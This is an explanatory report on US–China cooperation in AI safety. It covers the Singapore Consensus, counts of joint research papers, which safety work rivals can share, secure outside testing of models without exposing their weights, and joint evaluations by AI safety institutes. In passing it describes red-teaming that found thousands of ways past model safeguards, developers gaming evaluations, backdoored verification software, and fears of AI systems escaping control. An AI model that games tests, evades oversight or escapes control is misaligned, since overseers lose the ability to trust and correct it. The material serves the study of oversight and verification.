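The second exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 people from 13 countries. All eight committee members returned and six others joined them, including Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Large Chinese companies, including Ant Group and Huawei, also took part this time. The list still has important gaps, with nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or CAISI, the American government's testing body.

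Two private organisations helped the Singaporean government run the 2026 exchange. Concordia AI provided one of the three lead writers, and its head, Brian Tse, sat on the committee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, provided a member of the secretariat, and Max Tegmark represented it on the committee.

Everyone contributed as an individual, so a researcher at Huawei and another at OpenAI could comment on the same draft without their employers having to promise anything. The resulting document is useful evidence of what well-informed people were willing to put their names to, but it is much weaker than a commitment.

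### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Most of the structure survived from one edition to the next, and so did the central definitions.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members | 8 | 14 |
| Main areas of research | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
| Meaning of verification | Showing that a system meets its specification | Unchanged |
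| Metrology (the science of measurement) | A section of its own | No separate section |
| AI agents | Within the general scope | Separate sections on their design and infrastructure, and a companion report |

AI agents are systems that plan and act with little human oversight, for example by writing files or using websites. The companion report sets out ten principles for managing them. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Another is interruptibility, which means a person can stop the agent while it is working. The report puts the principles in context using rules and guidance from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

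The disappearance of the metrology section is a little surprising, because Tegmark and colleagues had called precise and repeatable measurement of AI risk an important open area of research. Rival countries need it more than most, since each must be able to repeat the other's result. The 2026 section on evaluations still covers some of the subject. In it, Casper and Mindermann ask for better documented and more reproducible tests. They want evaluators to record the system's version, the tools it had, how they questioned it and what counted as success. Two teams that leave out these details may disagree about a model simply because they set it up differently.

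The 2026 text also expresses more alarm. It reports that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help someone make biological weapons, and that other developers are about to release similar models with open weights. It warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years".

### What the 2026 text says about checking

Casper and Mindermann divide the verification of AI systems into three kinds of work, of which red-teaming is the most practical. In one competition, attackers found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 deployed systems, an average of over 3,000 per system. But red-teaming can only show that a fault exists, and Casper and Mindermann point out that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

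A second approach is to put a mathematical limit on the chance of some failure, as engineers do for jet engines and nuclear reactors. A rival government would find this far more reassuring than a list of failed attacks. Researchers cannot yet establish such limits for frontier models, so they may have more success with proofs about the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that confines it, or about code the model has written.

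The remaining work tries to explain why a system behaves as it does. Some researchers look for internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as deception, and some developers now use these methods to supplement their safety tests. Other researchers borrow experiments from psychology to test whether a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Casper and Mindermann are not sure that studying a model's internals offers much practical advantage over simpler methods, and they doubt that psychological experiments will ever provide very strong assurance.

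Outsiders need access to do most of this. The section on secure evaluation infrastructure describes an ideal called double-blindness. The examiner never sees the model's weights, which protects the developer's secrets. The developer never learns exactly which tests the examiner ran, so it can't prepare its model for them, which would make a good score meaningless. Casper and Mindermann report a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows better scrutiny and that secure methods can provide it. They also describe a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put into practice, so a lack of research is only part of the problem. Researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires and build systems efficient enough for routine use.

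One proposal is to use hardware to check promises rather than models. A chip could produce an attestation, which is cryptographic evidence about which software or model it ran. With suitable chips, a company or state could show who was running what, where and on how large a scale, while keeping the model secret. If a company had promised to stay below a limit on training, for example, each of its chips could sign a record of the calculations it performed, and an inspector could add up the records without seeing what the company had trained.

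Casper and Mindermann describe this as an area of mutual interest, their term for research that rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves, but only if the hardware is trustworthy. Cold War engineers proposed building information barriers together. That would be harder with AI chips, because they are also commercial products that American export controls aim to stop China from obtaining.

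Hardware might also help authorities monitor models that a company has not released. Developers usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and by 2026 they were using them to build new models and oversee safety tests. Outsiders know little about this use, and Casper and Mindermann say researchers still lack even basic measures of it, such as how a company divides its research between people and AI, or whether automated safety work keeps up with automated work on capabilities. They say this lack of information could hinder international agreements. A treaty limited to released models would leave out the ones that a rival government has most reason to worry about. Casper and Mindermann suggest building secure systems that would alert authorities when internal use passes a legal threshold.

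The fourth area, societal resilience, covers preparing for failures that these checks do not prevent. In 2025 it was a small part of the chapter on control. The 2026 writers gave it its own chapter because a growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough, particularly for open-weight models. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, repairing software faster and sharing reports of serious incidents, as competing aircraft manufacturers do with accident data.

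Resilience has a political advantage over verification because a country can do much of it without anyone else's consent. If American engineers repair a flaw in software that Chinese hospitals also use, both countries are safer and neither has to inspect the other. But the scientists also concede, by including resilience in the document, that examiners will not stop every dangerous model and that governments should prepare for those that get through.

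### A report that governments help to staff

Governments have a more formal role in the International AI Safety Report. The countries at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 asked for the series, and Bengio chairs it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content.

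Saying that a government "backs" the report therefore means roughly that it has nominated someone to the panel. The government has not accepted the findings or promised to act on them, so official nominees from Beijing and Brussels can advise on the same document while their governments disagree about what to do next.

The United States seems to have stayed out of the 2026 edition. A newsletter article, *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), reported that the US government declined to back it, while China, Britain and the European Union backed it. One newsletter is thin evidence, but the published totals are consistent with its claim. Tegmark and colleagues counted 33 governments behind the previous edition. If that count included the three international organisations, the total has fallen by one, to 32. The experts work independently of the governments that nominate the panel, so American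 scientists can still contribute, though there is probably no longer an official in Washington with a reason to read the drafts.

The report sets out what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage those risks. The Singapore Consensus builds on that evidence and lists the research that should come next. Neither contains a test that two countries have agreed to accept.

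### Is this more than a circle of friends?

The circle of participants is small. IDAIS lists nearly 50 signatories. Eleven of them signed all of the first three statements, and two of those 11 run the Safe AI Forum. Six of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement. Bengio convened the first dialogue, sat on both Singapore committees and chairs the International AI Safety Report. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues when they argue that rivals can safely share some safety research. Bucknall and Siddiqui both contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

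Four texts that repeat an idea are therefore not four independent judgments in its favour, since the same people may be repeating one judgment. Repeated meetings do help scientists work through drafts faster and speak more frankly, because they know each other. Cochran and Velikhov's work on the seismic project, for example, probably made it easier for them to organise their later experiment at sea. But scientists who meet often can also come to mistake their shared opinions for those of their countries.

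In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) argues that AI safety experts too often assume China shares their concerns. He writes that Chinese political leaders and company founders rarely describe AI as a threat to human existence, partly because they have less computing power and expect rapid AI self-improvement to be a long way off. They worry more about chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers, harm children or stir up unrest. If he is right, the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing red lines spoke for a minority, and their signatures are weak evidence of what their government would accept.

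This is a good objection to treating the statements as evidence of Chinese policy, but a weaker one to the scientific work, because people can agree on how to measure a danger even if they disagree about how much it matters. Chan also reports limited signs that Beijing is taking some large-scale threats, including cyberattacks, more seriously, and concerns about these threats are the most likely to support a joint test.

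Another weakness is that the participants gave up very little to reach agreement. The 2026 Consensus covers almost every branch of technical AI safety, from filtering training data to designing institutions for AI agents, and Casper and Mindermann admit that the contributors do not all agree on how to rank these subjects. A list this broad gives little help to a funding agency that has 30 applications and money for three projects. The 2026 Consensus does identify some more urgent items for policymakers, such as harder tests of cyber skills, but it does not rank the whole agenda.

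The usual defence is that shared definitions and priorities have to come first, which is persuasive for definitions. If Chinese examiners use "verification" to mean checking a system against its specification while American officials use it to mean inspecting a data centre, they can sign the same sentence and expect different things from it. The Consensus has kept one definition through two editions, although it presents its terms only as a way to avoid confusion and does not claim they are better than anyone else's. The participants in the 2024 workshop also had a point about formal standards, since countries that fix a test too early may be stuck with a bad one.

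The defence becomes less convincing with each new statement, because the AI dialogues and exchanges have so far produced only documents. The Cold War's Group of Scientific Experts was slow too, taking eight years to reach its first large trial, but that trial could show whether its system for exchanging data worked. In Singapore's account of its own work, the closest thing to a joint trial is the regional challenge, which tested how models handled languages and values, not whether they could help with an attack.

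After three years, it is hard to find a decision that any of these texts changed. IDAIS describes presentations to officials in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, but no law, budget or joint experiment that resulted from them. Casper and Mindermann say only that they hope their work will inform research funding. Officials seldom say which document changed their minds, so the statements may still have had an effect.

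The meetings' clearest influence has been on later texts. Scientists proposed red lines in Beijing and called for "verifiable" ones in Shanghai, and in 2026 the Singapore contributors asked for red lines clear enough to apply in practice. The Singapore section on hardware echoes the Venice request for verification research. This looks like progress in thinking, though largely among people who were already convinced.

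Casper and Mindermann themselves doubt that more research is the main need. They write that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year, and had known how to mitigate them, for years. Companies had too little commercial reason to use the known methods. Another consensus on research would not have prevented those incidents, but companies might have used the methods if the law or a customer had required it.

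Politics can also undo the goodwill that these meetings create. In September 2026, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Participants described a shared fear of very powerful systems escaping control, according to a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan republished in Arabic. Then Amodei published his essay calling for chip limits. Xiao Qian, a deputy dean at Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, which had joined the talks, said that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States but were worried and disappointed. She said the essay had given them the impression that there was less room for cooperation than they had expected.

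## How much do they research together, and which work can rivals safely share?

American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, but this collaboration has weakened since about 2019. Most of the evidence covers AI in general, and the evidence on joint safety research is older and much more limited.

### Counting joint papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted more than 46,000 AI papers with authors in both the United States and China over about ten years, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). The United States was China's largest partner, with Britain a distant second and Australia third.

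WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* gives a narrower but more recent count, from the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most prestigious in AI. Researchers at American and Chinese institutions worked together on 141 of the 5,290 papers (2.7 percent), nearly the same share as the year before (134 of 4,497, or 3.0 percent).

Longer series show a decline in collaboration. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a database of research papers. They describe collaboration peaking between 2017 and 2021, then a "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. Marina Zhang, the lead author, dated the peak of joint American–Chinese work on AI to 2019 in an interview for The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

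The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that has warned about research ties with China's military, finds the same peak year. Its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* draws on more than seven million papers up to 2024, although these cover 74 technologies rather than AI alone. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016, but now take part in slightly more than a quarter.

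Joint American–Chinese research across all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, but ETO found that AI was an exception. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 papers from selected journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. It reports that American authors became more likely to work with Chinese ones, but that Chinese authors became slightly less likely to work with Americans from 2017.

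Both trends can occur at once because the two countries' output grows at different speeds. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 papers, of which 100 are joint, so the joint share is 10 percent for both. Later, the Americans still publish 1,000, the Chinese publish 2,000, and 120 papers are joint. The American share rises to 12 percent and the Chinese share falls to 6 percent.

ASPI allows for this by dividing joint output by the geometric mean of the two countries' totals:

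*intensity* = *joint output* / √(*output of A* × *output of B*)

In the example, intensity falls from 0.100 to about 0.085, even though the number of joint papers rises by a fifth. (ASPI also gives less weight to papers that include authors from additional countries.) Intensity can therefore fall because each country is doing more domestic research, even if no joint project has ended. In ASPI's data, though, the unadjusted volume of American–Chinese work also fell after 2019.

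Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, describes less collaboration than the NeurIPS count suggests. He told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, and that people worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. The 141 papers show that some teams still collaborate, but the count leaves out projects that researchers were too nervous to start.

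The next counts may be lower. In March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published rules that appeared to bar all institutions under US sanctions, including several Chinese AI companies. They apologised and withdrew the rules after four days, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, which helps assess the country's scientists, refused to count papers accepted at that year's conference as academic achievements. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided not to submit anything. A lasting boycott would reduce the number of joint NeurIPS papers even if the same people kept working together and published elsewhere.

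Research may suffer when countries work separately. AlShebli, Memon and colleagues report in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint papers have more impact than the two countries' separate work. Some of this advantage may come from selection, since strong researchers find it easier to attract foreign partners.

### What the counts show about safety, Europe and Singapore

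The best figures on joint safety research come from ETO data that Bucknall and colleagues analysed in their 2025 paper on cooperation between rivals. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it kept that position, but most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so their figures end before the dialogues at Ditchley Park and Beijing could have affected them.

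These counts also classify authors by where they work, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American. They don't measure how much each co-author contributed, which may vary widely.

Europe has closer research ties with China than its governments' caution might suggest. China is the leading AI research partner of the European Union, Britain and the United States, according to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), which summarises an analysis of publications up to 2024 by the research technology company Digital Science. According to the same analysis, EU researchers work well with each other but less with the rest of the world.

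By contrast, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) describes EU countries as only loosely connected to one another. It covers almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and counts a link between two countries only if they collaborate much more than chance would predict. By that test, the United States had links with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, and China had links with 17, mostly neighbours and allies. The disagreement about Europe is probably due to different methods, since neighbouring countries can write many papers together without exceeding what their size would predict.

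Britain's research ties with China stopped growing in about 2021, according to ASPI's data on all 74 technologies. Funding for joint projects fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022, according to Britain's national research funder. Italy, by contrast, has steadily deepened its scientific work with China since the early 2010s.

The evidence about Singapore's researchers is better than the evidence about their papers. A dozen of the contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus work at Singaporean universities, where they can invite colleagues from both Beijing and California. Zhang and colleagues argue that governments should strengthen such "bridge" countries. These countries can help draft documents, but they cannot replace the American and Chinese laboratories that hold the models.

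### Signing a paper and running an experiment

The contributors to the Singapore Consensus worked together on a text, but the text is a list of research that somebody should do.

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties agree on goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated when they signed a statement on safe AI in Seoul in 2024. The American and British AI safety institutes collaborated later that year when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

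In 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes, which did not include China, ran a trial of joint testing. The British institute contributed Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Singapore contributed a similar tool called Moonshot. Each had built its tool alone, and they collaborated by using the tools together.

In 2015 Kaiming He and his team at Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Bill Gates had set up in 1998, introduced deep residual networks, the best-known technical result to come from an American–Chinese institution. Each group of layers in these networks adds its output to its input, which lets engineers train much deeper networks than before. The work had nothing to do with safety, and it greatly increased what AI systems could do, which is the sort of result that worries people about working with a rival. A database that sorts authors by employer or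 location would not count the paper as joint, because its authors all worked at the same laboratory.

The 2026 verification paper by Shih, Song and their Chinese and Western colleagues comes closer to Dong's proposal. It lays the groundwork for joint tests, but researchers still have to run them.

### Four ways cooperation could backfire

Bucknall and colleagues ask which of this work rivals could do without harming themselves. They identify four risks.

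One risk of joint safety research is that it makes AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Developers use this method to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions. A government that wants certain abilities for itself would not want a joint project to spread them.

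A related risk is that one rival gains more than the other. Even research that appears to help both equally may let the country that is behind catch up, because that country also learns from its partner's staff, data and equipment.

Cooperation could also expose secrets that are not about AI. Suppose two countries study how much damage an AI system could do to their power grids. A realistic study would need details of how those grids work and where they are weak, which neither would want to give the other.

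Finally, a partner could misuse the access a project gives it. It could hide a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides use, or divert shared computers to its own research.

The authors then rate four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
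| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

No area is rated above "moderate" risk, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the authors chose areas where cooperation had begun or where prominent groups had called for it. They did not rate training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, although they use that technique to illustrate the danger. They also did not try to measure each area's benefits. Although they write about rivals in general, none of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation. Chinese specialists might have different worries, such as inspectors in Chinese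 data centres learning how those centres cope with a shortage of advanced chips.

### Why verification and protocols come out ahead

Bucknall and colleagues use "verification" for both system verification and compliance verification, in which one party checks another's claim. The parties can limit what this work reveals by choosing claims whose content both already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. A pilot could confirm that an airbase was where its owner said it was, but could not photograph everything on it in fine detail.

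They consider four kinds of verification research:

- Formal verification, which relies on mathematical proof, could turn up properties that the developer did not know about, so it carries a little more risk than the rest.
- Verifiable audits let outsiders confirm that a reported test result is accurate, or that a developer trained a model on the data it named.
- Compute verification checks how a company or state has used its chips.
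- Content verification identifies text, images or video that an AI system produced, for example by means of a hidden watermark.

The remaining danger is mainly in the equipment. Engineers who design a device for checking chips may need to know a great deal about the chips, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. One proposal is to publish the designs and pay outsiders who find faults. This should catch many deliberate flaws, though it works better for software, which anyone can read, than for a finished chip.

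Protocols are safer still to share because they mostly consist of common knowledge. The paper's examples include common rules for companies' safety plans, a shared definition of an AI "incident", standards for protecting model weights, and joint reviews of the evidence such as the International AI Safety Report. Scientists could agree on what an incident report should contain, for example, without sharing any code.

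A protocol that gets low ratings because it contains only common knowledge does not answer the questions that scientists have not solved. Bucknall and colleagues also note that governments and companies have used standards to promote their own interests, although they consider Chinese misuse of standards bodies the exception. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe supposedly independent expertise.

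Infrastructure means the tools and machines that safety researchers use. Software for running tests is fairly harmless, and several countries already publish theirs. Tools for supervising an AI system while it works also seem less risky to share than tests of dangerous abilities. A shared computing centre would be more useful to researchers who cannot afford to study large models, but it would also be more dangerous, because the chips that run safety experiments can also train weapon systems. Joint management might make this misuse easier to notice.

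Evaluations vary most in how safely rivals can share them. Two countries can safely study whether a test gives the same result twice or whether a model was trained on the questions, and they can test models for false or biased statements. But testers who want to measure the most a model can do have to learn how to improve its performance, and a rival can use what they learn. For instance, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products.

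### A chip check and a hacking test

To confirm which model ran on a particular chip, American and Chinese engineers could design a procedure in which the chip signs a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights. An inspector would then compare it with the fingerprint of the model that the owner declared.

The two sides would have to share the procedure, the software that checks the signature, and some facts about the chip. None of this would make a model more capable. The inspector could use the fingerprint to check whether two sets of weights were the same, but not to learn what the weights were. The engineers could work on an older chip that both countries can buy, so neither has to explain its latest design.

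The serious risk is a hidden flaw in the verification procedure. If Chinese or American engineers knew how to forge a signature, their government could run a forbidden model while appearing to comply. The damage would come years later, after both governments had begun to rely on the procedure. Each side would therefore want its own specialists to try to break it, and neither should accept a part it cannot examine.

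If the same two groups wanted a joint test set for cyberattack skill, they would need computer systems for a model to break into, a solution for each task, a scoring method, and some idea of how to get a model to try its hardest.

If each side contributes 50 tasks based on flaws it has not made public, it gives the other side 50 working attacks and reveals which software its experts have studied and how good they are. Tasks based on old, public flaws would avoid this, but they tend to be the least useful for measuring a model's skill, because the model may have read about those flaws during training and a high score might then reflect only memory.

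A military laboratory can also use a good test set to build a better hacking model, by running the set after every change and keeping the changes that raise the score. The chip check can't be used this way, because it only shows whether a model matches its fingerprint.

Engineers can keep much of the sensitive information out of the chip check because it is incidental to the work. In the hacking test, the attacks themselves are sensitive, and removing them leaves nothing to measure. This is awkward for anyone who wants scientists to begin with the most urgent risks, since Casper and Mindermann list harder tests of cyber skills among the research priorities for policymakers.

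The two countries could still agree on how to set up a test, how long a model may try and what counts as success. They could practise together on tasks built from publicly known flaws, while each country keeps its hardest tasks private and publishes only the scores. They would then learn whether their separate tests rate the same models as dangerous, though they would not have a common measurement.

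### Does safety research help products and armies?

Sceptics reasonably object that sharing safety research can also make a rival's AI more useful. A safer model is usually easier to sell, because customers want one that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. Armies want much the same, and a method that stops an AI agent from exceeding its orders in a hospital could also make it more dependable on a battlefield. American institutions might then help a rival's armed forces while believing they were only preventing accidents.

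The way governments talk about safety reinforces this view. Some AI "safety" institutions have changed their names, which China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets as a shift from reducing a common risk to maximising a competitive advantage. It also says American policy now treats frontier AI as an export to promote rather than a shared risk to govern with other countries. Officials who think this way will see sharing a safety method as helping a competitor.

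Bucknall and colleagues reply that the risk depends on the area. This is convincing for methods of confirming which model ran on a chip, which seem unlikely to help anyone build a better missile, but less so for training methods, where the feature that makes a model safe may also make it useful. The sceptics are probably right about training methods, and rivals who want to limit the danger should leave most of them out of joint projects.

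Even a research area is too broad a category for deciding what to approve. A joint test for biased statements and a joint test for hacking both count as evaluations, but they differ far more in what they reveal than evaluations and verification projects do on average. A university or ministry would do better to ask what each project's results would let the partner do that it cannot do already. If the researchers plan to publish everything, the partner can read it without taking part, so cooperation adds only what colleagues learn from each other in person and any access to machines and unpublished data.

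### Safety knowledge as a public good

The scientists who met in Venice called AI safety a global public good. Economists use this term for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A published method for stopping a model from helping to make a biological weapon fits this definition quite well. Chinese and American developers can both use it, and people in both countries benefit if they do.

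This gives a government a selfish reason to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries stood to gain from avoiding an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons.

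Casper and Mindermann make a similar claim about AI. They call research on managing its risks an area of mutual interest, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. That exception is broad, because the companies with the most capable models treat much of their work on them as secret.

Research that is a public good also tends to be underfunded, even when nobody disputes its value. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 7 to each of two countries. The combined benefit of 14 exceeds the cost, but either country would lose 3 by paying for it alone. If they split the cost, each gains 2, but a country that expects the other to pay can contribute nothing and gain 7. A joint fund could solve this, provided each country can see the other's contribution.

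Some safety work also stops being useful once everyone has it. For instance, a published test is of little use once developers train their models to pass it. Hacking tasks are also dangerous to release, so examiners have two reasons to keep them private. Examiners can still publish the method for running a test, which is another reason to share procedures rather than questions.

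## How can outside scientists test a model without seeing its weights or secrets?

Anyone with an account can question a closed model without seeing its weights. But the questions usually go to a computer the developer controls, so the developer can read them and choose which version of the model answers. A fair outside test has to protect the examiners' secrets as well as the developer's, but current arrangements mostly protect the developer's.

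### What each side hides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *H* be what a party wants to hide and *N* what it needs to learn from the other party, with *o* for the model's owner and *t* for the tester. The problem arises when

*H*ₒ ∩ *N*ₜ ≠ ∅ and *H*ₜ ∩ *N*ₒ ≠ ∅

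In words, each party needs something that the other wants to keep secret.

Nearly everything a model's owner might want to hide could be useful to testers. The owner wants to hide the weights, which may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and the design and training methods, which competitors could copy. It may also want to hide its training data, which can contain private or copyrighted material, and the details of its safeguards, which would help people get around them.

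Testers mainly want to hide their questions so that none end up in the model's training data, even accidentally through the developer's logs. Questions about cyberattacks may also contain information that a government considers secret.

It can be worth hiding even the test method from the developer. Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected the official emissions test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Bucknall and his co-authors point out that an AI developer would not need a way to detect tests, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing and keeps control of the model throughout.

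Model owners want to know that testers are keeping to the agreed limits and protecting what they learn. The easiest way to check is to watch the testers work, but this shows the owners the test questions.

Some developers promise certain customers that they will not keep any data, but testers can't reliably confirm this. So the creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Testers can't insist on better terms because most outside testing is voluntary, and a developer can refuse to take part.

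Tests might work better with less secrecy. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of this help by giving testers deeper access, although the testers may then waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Secret tests are also hard for the public to criticise, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet the testers. That might work within one country, but the United States and China would first have to find a body they both trusted.

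### A secure test, step by step

Suppose an American developer and a foreign institute want to know how often a model can solve a set of hacking tasks. Engineers have demonstrated parts of the following procedure, but it is not yet routine.

1. The two sides agree on a protocol. It names the model version, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the scoring rule and exactly what each side will learn. They settle this before the run, so neither can change the pass mark after seeing the score.
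2. The institute seals its test set by encrypting the questions and publishing a fingerprint of them, which would change if anyone altered a single character. The developer can't read the questions, and the institute can't swap in harder ones later. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights in the same way.
3. Both sides load their encrypted files into an isolated computing environment with no outside connection. One candidate is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine.
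4. Software inside the environment unlocks the files, puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. Specialists from both sides have already examined this software, because a dishonest version could smuggle out the weights or the questions.
5. Only the agreed result comes out, such as the total number of tasks solved. The complete answers would tell the developer a great deal about the questions, and a tester who could choose the output freely might copy the weights a little at a time. The information barriers designed for inspecting nuclear warheads limited their output to "yes" or "no" for the same reason.
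6. The environment signs a record of both fingerprints, the software and the score. Anyone who doubts the result later can check that it belongs to that model and that test.

Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that used a secure enclave. The setup could run only benchmarks, and the tester had to see the model's architecture. Other researchers have used cryptography to prove that an audit ran correctly without revealing the model, but their methods let the developer see the whole audit.

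A neutral intermediary could run the tests without new technology by looking at everything and telling each side only what the protocol allows. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary to be honest. Singapore is an obvious candidate, but an office that held an American company's weights and another country's hacking tasks would be a clear target for spies.

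Secrecy also prevents anyone from reading the model's answers to check whether the test itself worked. The joint exercises described below suggest that this is a serious loss.

### How much access supports which conclusion

A tester can draw stronger conclusions with deeper access. The table lists the main levels of access, using the kinds that Bucknall and his co-authors discuss.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
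|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The public product did this when someone asked | Which version answered, and what it could do without safeguards |
| Queries to an identified version, with output probabilities | How often this version behaves this way, with less random error | What the safeguards are hiding |
| A version without safeguards | Roughly how much the model can do, and how much the safeguards help | Abilities that the tester failed to bring out |
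| Internal activations and weights | Whether a systematic search finds hidden weaknesses, and perhaps what the model represents internally | How to interpret much of what the tester sees |
| Training data and company documents | Whether the model had seen similar questions, and how the company responds to warnings | Whether the records are complete |

Output probabilities are the chances a model assigns to each possible next word. If it gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a 12 percent chance, the tester can read that figure directly instead of estimating it by asking the question hundreds of times. Outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out some details of a model's design, but a contract might be enough to deter a known tester from trying.

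Testers who can see a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs, can automate the search for inputs that defeat its safeguards.

The meaning of a test result can depend on the model's training data. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing was less impressive to anyone who knew that people had posted many TikZ drawings of animals online, and the model may have learned from them.

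As Casper and Mindermann point out, the danger from a worrying test result depends partly on whether the company acts on it or plays it down. Questioning the model won't reveal which the company does, but company documents can help.

Foreign scientists who test a closed model will usually only be able to query it. With an open-weight model, they can remove the safeguards and study the activations, although the developer may keep the training data and internal documents private.

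### What the joint tests found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint testing exercises. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and the network published results from the third in July 2025. American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls a "proof-of-concept". The later two were larger and mainly meant to improve testing methods.

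| | Second exercise: languages | Third exercise: leaks and fraud | Third exercise: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One closed and one open-weight, both unnamed | Two open models, both unnamed |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with some separate runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office |
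| Material | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | 119 hacking challenges |
| Average result | Acceptable answers 85% and 74% of the time | Safe behaviour about 46% and 23% of the time | Scores depended mostly on the set of challenges |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found no such consistent pattern when models acted as agents. The agents behaved safely much less often than the chatbots in the first exercise, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

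Some results differed because of translation. Canadian testers found that a Cantonese question about copying T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada. In the agent tests, translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed, so the tool failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

The institutes had more trouble with scoring, for which they used AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human readers. In the language exercise, the AI judges and human readers disagreed on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. A common mistake by the AI judges was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair, one model mentioned legal and ethical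 concerns but also explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted this answer, but the human reader did not.

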